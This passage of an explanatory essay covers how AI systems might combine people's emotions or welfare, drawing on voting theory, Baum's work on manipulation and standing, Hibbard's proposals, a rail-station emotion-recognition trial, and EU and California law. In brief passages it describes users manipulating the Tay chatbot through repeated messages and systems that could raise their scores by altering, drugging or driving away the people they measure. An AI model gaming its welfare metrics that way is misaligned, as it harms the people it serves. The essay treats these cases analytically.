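People can also feel pressure to look happier than they are. An employee who thinks her manager will see the readings has a reason to look cheerful in a job that makes her miserable. A group signal would then show no need for change, and would be most misleading in workplaces where people are afraid to complain.

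### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, under broad conditions, only a dictatorship ensures that nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. The result applies to rules that pick one winner, when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. In a dictatorship, one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

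Voting honestly in an election can leave a voter with a worse result. For example, two people vote for the beach, two vote for the city, and ties go to the beach. Ana likes the mountains best and the city second. If she votes for the mountains, the beach wins on the tie-break, but if she votes for the city, the city wins by three votes to two.

The proof connects this problem to Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule cannot be manipulated and the beach wins. If Ana now moves the beach up her ranking and changes nothing else, the beach must still win. To see why, imagine that the city won instead:

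- If Ana's new ranking puts the beach above the city, then someone with that ranking would do better by reporting the old one.
- If the new ranking still puts the city above the beach, then so did the old one, and someone with the old ranking would do better by reporting the new one.

Either way, somebody gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption. A rule with this property can be turned into a group ranking. The ranking places option A above option B if A wins when everyone moves both to the top of their list without changing the order of the two. This ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so somebody must be a dictator.

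Gibbard's version is especially relevant to emotion recognition because it doesn't require people to report rankings. They could press buttons, give scores or make facial expressions. If at least three results are possible and nobody is a dictator, no system can guarantee that everyone always has one display that is best for them whatever the others do. The theorem applies only to displays people can choose, not to an involuntary blush.

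The theorem has important exceptions. With two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Nor does anyone have a reason to lie about a shared thermostat if people like a setting less the further it is from their ideal, and the system picks the middle of an odd number of reported ideals. Someone who wants more heat than the chosen setting is already above the middle, so naming a higher temperature doesn't change the result. Averaging the reported ideals can reward exaggeration. If three people want 20, 22 and 25°C, the average is 22.3°C, but the third person can raise it to 25°C by claiming to want 33°C.

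The system can also follow a randomly chosen person. Nobody then gains by lying, as the discussion of chatbots showed, but this rule can waste a lot of welfare. If people care about money in a suitably simple way, the system can instead charge each person for the loss that their report causes others, so that exaggerating costs more than it gains. This may work for shared equipment, but few people would want an office that charges those who look unhappy.

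The theorem proves only that some situation exists in which one person could gain by lying, not that people will lie often or successfully. To find that situation, a person usually needs to know what others will report, and in a large group one person's report rarely changes the result. The theorem is therefore a reason to check how easily people can exploit a given rule, rather than to treat all rules as equally bad.

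### Judging manipulation

False reports are only one way to influence a group decision. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values and so produces a result the actor prefers. Designers can ask loaded questions or choose the aggregation rule that favours their own view. Outsiders can hack the system, feed it inputs designed to confuse it, or change what people value through propaganda.

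The definition is so broad that it includes teaching ethics, which changes people's values and which Baum thinks is good. He therefore needs a way to tell good manipulation from bad, and suggests three tests as a starting point:

- whether an existing process of collective choice, such as a country's democratic laws, supports or opposes it
- whether it improves or worsens the way the system decides who counts, measures their values or combines them
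- whether it is good or bad according to an ethical theory that does not depend on people's combined values.

The second test gives sensible results for exaggeration. If a camera measures Dev's feelings correctly, exaggerating them makes the measurement less accurate. But if he has Parkinson's disease and the camera registers only half of what he feels, doubling his display makes the measurement more accurate. Someone who saw only the display could not tell the two cases apart.

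The third test matters because the first two can fail to rule out terrible acts. Suppose a system counts the values of everyone alive, and someone kills the people who disagree with him. Baum points out that the killing is neutral by the second test, because the dead no longer count. It fails the first test only where people have outlawed murder through a collective process, which may not have happened under a dictatorship. Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely on combined values alone.

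The contentment drug raises the same problem. If the rule is to satisfy whatever values people have at the time, a system can drug people and still measure and combine their new values correctly. Anyone who objects has to appeal to a law against drugging people or a moral view about how people may be changed, or argue for a different rule, such as Hibbard's.

Baum doesn't say what to do when the tests disagree, and people will disagree about which ethical theory to use in the third test. He suggests that a system could combine approaches, for example by maximising total experienced welfare and following people's combined values where doing so would reduce the total only slightly. That would limit the damage from manipulated values. But he recognises that someone could manipulate a welfare-based system too, by altering how much people or other sentient beings can feel. A designer using this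 hybrid would still need a rule against changing people to raise the total.

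## Who is counted, and who decides

The earlier examples started with a fixed list of people, usually Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Somebody has to draw up that list, and adding or removing a name can change the result as much as changing the rule for combining their numbers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions that designers have to make: whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to aggregate the measurements. Designers of a system that combines estimates of welfare face the same decisions.

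Some AI designers have hoped to avoid ethical decisions by building a system that learns its values from society. Coherent extrapolated volition is one such proposal. Another is "bottom-up" ethics, in which an AI picks up values from the people it deals with, much as a child does. Baum replies that society has many combined views, and that the three decisions determine which one the AI finds.

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

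Suppose three cleaners work at night in the office that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev use by day. Ana, Ben and Chloe think the heating should follow the daytime staff's readings alone, while Dev and the cleaners think the cleaners should count too. If only the daytime staff vote, they exclude the cleaners by three to one. If all seven vote, they include the cleaners by four to three. Each electorate votes to stay as it is, so neither result shows which electorate is right. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first got the vote when men voted to let them have it.

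Choosing an aggregation rule is circular in the same way. Suppose the four colleagues agree to use whichever rule gives the best results. Option A has the highest total, B the highest product and C the highest minimum, so the sum, the Nash product and maximin each give the best results by their own standard.

Baum illustrates the measurement problem with an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will speed, while one that asks her how people ought to drive will save fuel. Either method could arguably reveal her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The studies found annual rates from −6% to infinity, and much of that range appears to come from differences in method. At −6%, a loss of 100 in fifty years' time counts as about 2,200 today. At 5% it counts as about 9, and at an infinite rate it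 counts as nothing.

Designers could instead try to work out what people would want after careful thought. They would then have to decide whether people think alone or in discussion, and for how long. Careful thought can also lead to conclusions that almost everyone rejects. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong.

Despite this circularity, some starting lists are better than others. A list that is too short is harder to correct than one that is too long, because people on the list can vote to remove others but those left off can't vote to join. This is a reason to start with everyone the decision affects, but it is a moral argument that the designer has to defend without relying on the vote. Baum accepts that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, but denies that it can remove their influence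 entirely.

### People the system measures, affects and serves

An AI system's decision usually affects more people than the system measures. A self-driving car can learn from its passengers, who may like to travel fast. According to Baum, one study found that a self-driving car's energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how engineers program it to drive. Everyone else bears the pollution, but a car that learns only from its passengers gives them no standing. The people whose interests a system is meant to advance can be a third group.

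The difference also matters inside a single room.

A colleague who sits behind a pillar, out of the camera's view, feels the heating as much as anyone, but the system has no estimate of her comfort. It will set the same temperature whether she is comfortable or freezing. Another camera or a button on her desk would fix this.

An AI system with a microphone in a nursery can use a baby's crying to estimate his welfare, but the baby has no views on how to run the nursery. A system that combines people's views has to leave him out or let somebody speak for him, while one that combines welfare can count him directly. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and suggests that excluding children may not matter greatly if their parents have standing. That is plausible for most decisions, but not where a parent's convenience conflicts with the child's comfort. Counting the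 baby directly is also difficult, because he may cry at discomforts that an adult would ignore, and nobody can ask him questions to calibrate the estimate.

**A person who shows little emotion** may be in view and on the list, but her readings barely change. Like Dev's polite smile, those readings can lead a system using maximin to help someone who is better off than she is.

A designer can therefore test whether someone has standing by asking whether a large change in that person's welfare could change what the system does. The colleague behind the pillar fails this test, and the person who shows little emotion may fail it too, even though she is on the list.

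The opposite problem is that some people count more than once. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities by writing to it repeatedly. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. A company that adds up thumbs-up ratings has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a user who rates fifty answers has fifty times the influence of a user who rates one.

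Animals and AI systems could also have standing. Baum argues that if farm robots learned their values only from people, they could continue the mistreatment of livestock, or worsen it by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. Giving cows standing would require inferring what they want from their behaviour or brain activity, which is harder than reading Dev's face. AI systems raise another problem because people can copy them. If each copy had an equal vote, a thousand copies of one system would outvote the four colleagues, and whoever made the copies would control the heating. But if AI systems have interests that matter, it would be hard to justify ignoring them just because they are numerous.

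### People who die, leave or are not yet born

A system's actions can change who is counted. Hibbard noted in 2002 that rewarding average happiness can reward the deaths of unhappy people, so his later formulas score the dead at 0 and leave out anyone not yet born. The table applies this idea to births as well as to Dev's death under option A, where the four people have scores of 10, 9, 9 and 1. It does not include the extra weight for the worse off.

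| Change under option A | Average of the living | Sum | Lowest among the living | Average over the original four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 29 | 1 | 7.25 |
| Dev dies | 9.33 | 28 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Four people are born who have 9 each | 8.13 | 65 | 1 | 7.25 |
| Ten people are born who have 1 each | 2.79 | 39 | 1 | 7.25 |

The sum gives no reward for Dev's death unless his welfare is below zero, but it rewards the birth of ten people whose lives are as bad as his. In an extreme version of this, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, any population of very happy people has a lower total than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. The average of the living also rewards births if the newcomers are happier than average, even though this doesn't help Dev. Only the last column gives no reward for any of the three changes.

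An average can also rise misleadingly when unhappy people leave. If Dev finds the office unbearable and starts working from home, the average reading there rises to 9.33, as it would if he had died. Users who give up on a chatbot stop rating it, so its approval can rise because it drove away the people it served worst. Applying Hibbard's remedy here would mean keeping people on the list after they leave. But scoring them at 0 would be wrong for a user who left because her problem was solved, so a company would have to ask people why they stopped using the chatbot.

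Scoring death at 0 creates another problem: Hibbard's ratings run from 0 to 1, so no life can rate lower than death. If a patient in agony wants to stop treatment, keeping him alive still scores higher than letting him die, as long as his rating is even slightly above 0. Giving death a higher score would respect his wish but bring back the original danger. If death scored 2 in the table, Dev's death would raise the average over the original four from 7.25 to 7.5.

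If people not yet born are left out, they count only as far as people alive today care about them. Suppose an option gives each of the four colleagues one more point but takes five points from each of forty people in the next century. The machine would approve it unless the four cared enough about the forty to lower their own ratings. Most people care about their descendants, but Baum cites evidence that people tend to value future generations less than the present one. If the machine updates its list whenever it relearns people's values, newborns will eventually be added, but possibly too late to prevent the harm.

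Baum considers letting living people act as proxies for future people. Somebody then has to choose the proxies and decide how much weight they get. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive now, so giving each of them the same weight as a living person might leave the present generation with almost no influence.

A compromise would be to count future people who will exist whatever the machine does, but give it no credit for creating extra ones. This works for a decision about next year's births but badly for large decisions with distant effects. As Parfit pointed out, such decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed whatever the machine did.

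### When the system serves its operator

An AI system can measure people's emotions accurately without serving those people's interests. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of its effects on other people. Suppose a shop uses cameras to find out which music puts customers in a mood to spend. The system may serve the shop well, but it uses customers' moods only to predict sales. One way to find out whom such a system serves is to ask what it would do if a change made customers happier but lost the shop money.

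Hibbard expected this conflict in 2002, predicting that corporations would want intelligent machines that maximise profits and governments would want ones that are effective in war. He thought companies could still make money from machines built to value everyone, and he wanted regulation like the rules that require safety equipment in cars. He also thought the public would have to demand regulation before any disaster, because very intelligent machines could dominate the debate about their own regulation. The comparison with cars is helpful but incomplete, because a regulator can test seat belts by crashing a car but could not learn what a shop's software tries to maximise by watching its cameras.

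In June 2024, WIRED reported on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained through a freedom of information request. They showed that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, had tried out AI cameras at eight stations, including Euston and Waterloo in London. Much of the work concerned safety, such as detecting people on the tracks, but in one arrangement cameras near the ticket barriers sent images of passengers to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated their age, sex and emotions. The documents suggested that these estimates could be used to measure passengers' satisfaction, and that the data could help to increase income from advertising and shops.

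These two aims can require different actions. If passengers look miserable on a crowded concourse, the station could use that reading to justify either adding seats or selling the space to a café. Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trials, told WIRED that the emotion analysis had stopped during the tests and that it had stored no images while the analysis was running. Network Rail did not answer WIRED's questions about the trials, including whether it still used emotion detection.

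### The European ban and the duties elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition mainly according to where it takes place. As *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* explains, the term covers AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, gestures or voices. The listed emotions include anger, sadness, satisfaction and amusement. Pain and fatigue are excluded because they are physical states. Detecting a smile does not count either, unless the system uses the smile to infer an emotion.

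Feeling cold is probably a physical state too, so the definition probably wouldn't cover a heating system like the one in Seoul. It might cover a system that inferred from workers' faces how satisfied they were with the temperature.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

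Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that interpret it broadly. Under them, the ban applies to job interviews as well as to work itself, and it protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A call centre may use voice recognition to detect anger in its customers but not in its staff, except to train staff when the results cannot affect their assessment or promotion.

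The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and general monitoring of wellbeing or stress does not qualify. An employer therefore can't use cameras to track the staff's average mood, even if the only aim is to make them happier.

Although the ban refers to "a natural person", the Commission's list of banned systems includes those that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams by inferring emotions from voices and images in video calls. Combining the estimates into a team score afterwards doesn't make them lawful. The ban doesn't protect a concert audience, who are neither at work nor in class, but software that averages readings of their faces still meets the definition because it has to infer each person's emotion first. The hardest case is a system that labels a whole scene without analysing individuals, or measures only how loud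 a crowd is, because its operator could argue that it doesn't infer any particular person's emotions.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but "high-risk", a category with duties such as risk management, human oversight and checks for bias in training data. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Models already on the market by then generally don't have to meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly.

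A separate duty to tell people when a system is reading their emotions still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The new regulation's four-month extension for transparency rules covers only the marking of AI-generated content.

A station in the EU could therefore run a trial like Network Rail's on passengers if it informed them and complied with data protection law, but it would have to exclude its own staff from the analysis. The Commission makes the same point about supermarkets that use cameras to detect suspicious customers.

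The definition leaves out systems that infer emotions only from what people write. An article in EUobserver objects that this excludes many chatbots, mental health apps and customer service tools, some of which people rely on for emotional support. The objection is strong, because a company looking for signs of unhappiness among its employees could learn as much by analysing their messages as by filming them.

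### California's AB 1883

A new California law, AB 1883, covers that case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from their nervous systems (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). Surveillance tools include any system that collects employees' communications, so the law can apply to emails as well as faces.

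| | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Work and education | Work |
| Whom it protects | Workers of any status, job applicants, pupils and students | Employees |
| Data | Biometric | Any that a surveillance tool collects |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, and some federal aerospace and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation, besides other remedies |

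Like the EU ban, AB 1883 refers to individuals. A team average calculated from an estimate for each employee seems to violate it, because the employer has already inferred individuals' emotional states. It is less clear whether a label for a whole scene would violate it, and the statute has no equivalent of the Commission's example about team calls.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. One version collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) would have banned tools "capable of" recognising emotions. The final law bans only using them for that purpose, so an employer can keep a camera that has the feature but can't use the feature. The law's safety exception is broad and undefined. A National Law Review article written before the signing suggests that the exception might permit tools that detect burnout among doctors, which would go well beyond what the Commission allows.

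Lawyers disagree about whether employees can sue. That article in the National Law Review says they can. Another article there (2026), written after the signing, says the law doesn't give them that right, though they may be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. Hunton mentions only enforcement by the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

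The bill's history probably explains the disagreement. An earlier version let workers or their representatives sue for damages. Legislators deleted that provision but kept a sentence under which "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover a penalty. The final text lets the Commissioner and prosecutors bring civil actions, and the remedies it lists, including punitive damages, apply to those actions. The better reading is therefore that employees can't sue for damages under this law but may still receive a penalty. The text doesn't make clear how an employee would claim the penalty.

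The size of the penalty is uncertain too, because the law doesn't define a violation. For an employer that monitors 100 people for a year, the maximum would be $50,000 if each person counts once, but $1.3 million if each person counts once in each of 26 pay periods.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had considered an earlier version in April. Its *AB 1883* (2026) argues that people should not have to give up their privacy to get a job. This is a good reason for a ban rather than a consent form, since an employee who needs the job can hardly refuse to sign. But neither law specifies how the designer of a permitted system should combine estimates of people's emotions or welfare.

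### Who might choose the rule

The developer usually chooses the rule by default. Developers can test how often different rules lead to different decisions, and a system needs some setting for users who never change it. But developers don't know details such as Dev's peanut allergy, and few of the people their systems affect can remove the developers. Baum adds that AI developers are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds.

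The operator knows more about the people in the room. An office manager, for example, can find out who is always cold and why. But she also pays the heating bill, so she has a reason to prefer whichever rule saves energy. Publishing the rule and its aim would at least make that preference easier to detect.

Legislators answer to voters and can protect people who have little bargaining power, as both bans do. They are better suited to setting limits than to choosing between the Nash product and maximin for every shared office. Children, most foreigners and everyone not yet born cannot vote for them, so leaving the decision to a legislature also means accepting its answer about who is counted.

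Finally, the people affected could choose the rule. If they already know what each rule will do, a vote on rules is just a vote on options. Ana, Ben and Chloe do best under option A, so they would outvote Dev three to one and choose the sum. They might choose differently if they chose a rule for the whole coming year, before they knew who would be uncomfortable in which week. This is a practical version of Rawls's thought experiment. Choosing in advance protects people less well if their disadvantage is permanent. If Dev has a medical condition that always makes him cold, everyone already knows who will need the most help, and his protection shouldn't depend on a majority.

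People can also have preferences about how much their own welfare should count. Ana may sincerely think Dev's comfort matters more than hers. If all four agreed to give Dev's welfare three times the weight of anyone else's, the weighted sum would again pick B. Their agreement would justify those weights better than a designer's opinion would. If they proposed different weights, the system would need a rule for combining the proposals, and Baum's circle would begin again. In practice, they can stop once they accept a procedure, or once all the procedures they disagree about lead to the same option.

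Even a unanimous choice can be unfair. Someone who has deferred to others for years may ask for little weight, just as people who adapt to deprivation may learn to want little. If Dev proposed that his own welfare should count for nothing, the other three could agree and choose A, but they would have good reason to ask him why first.
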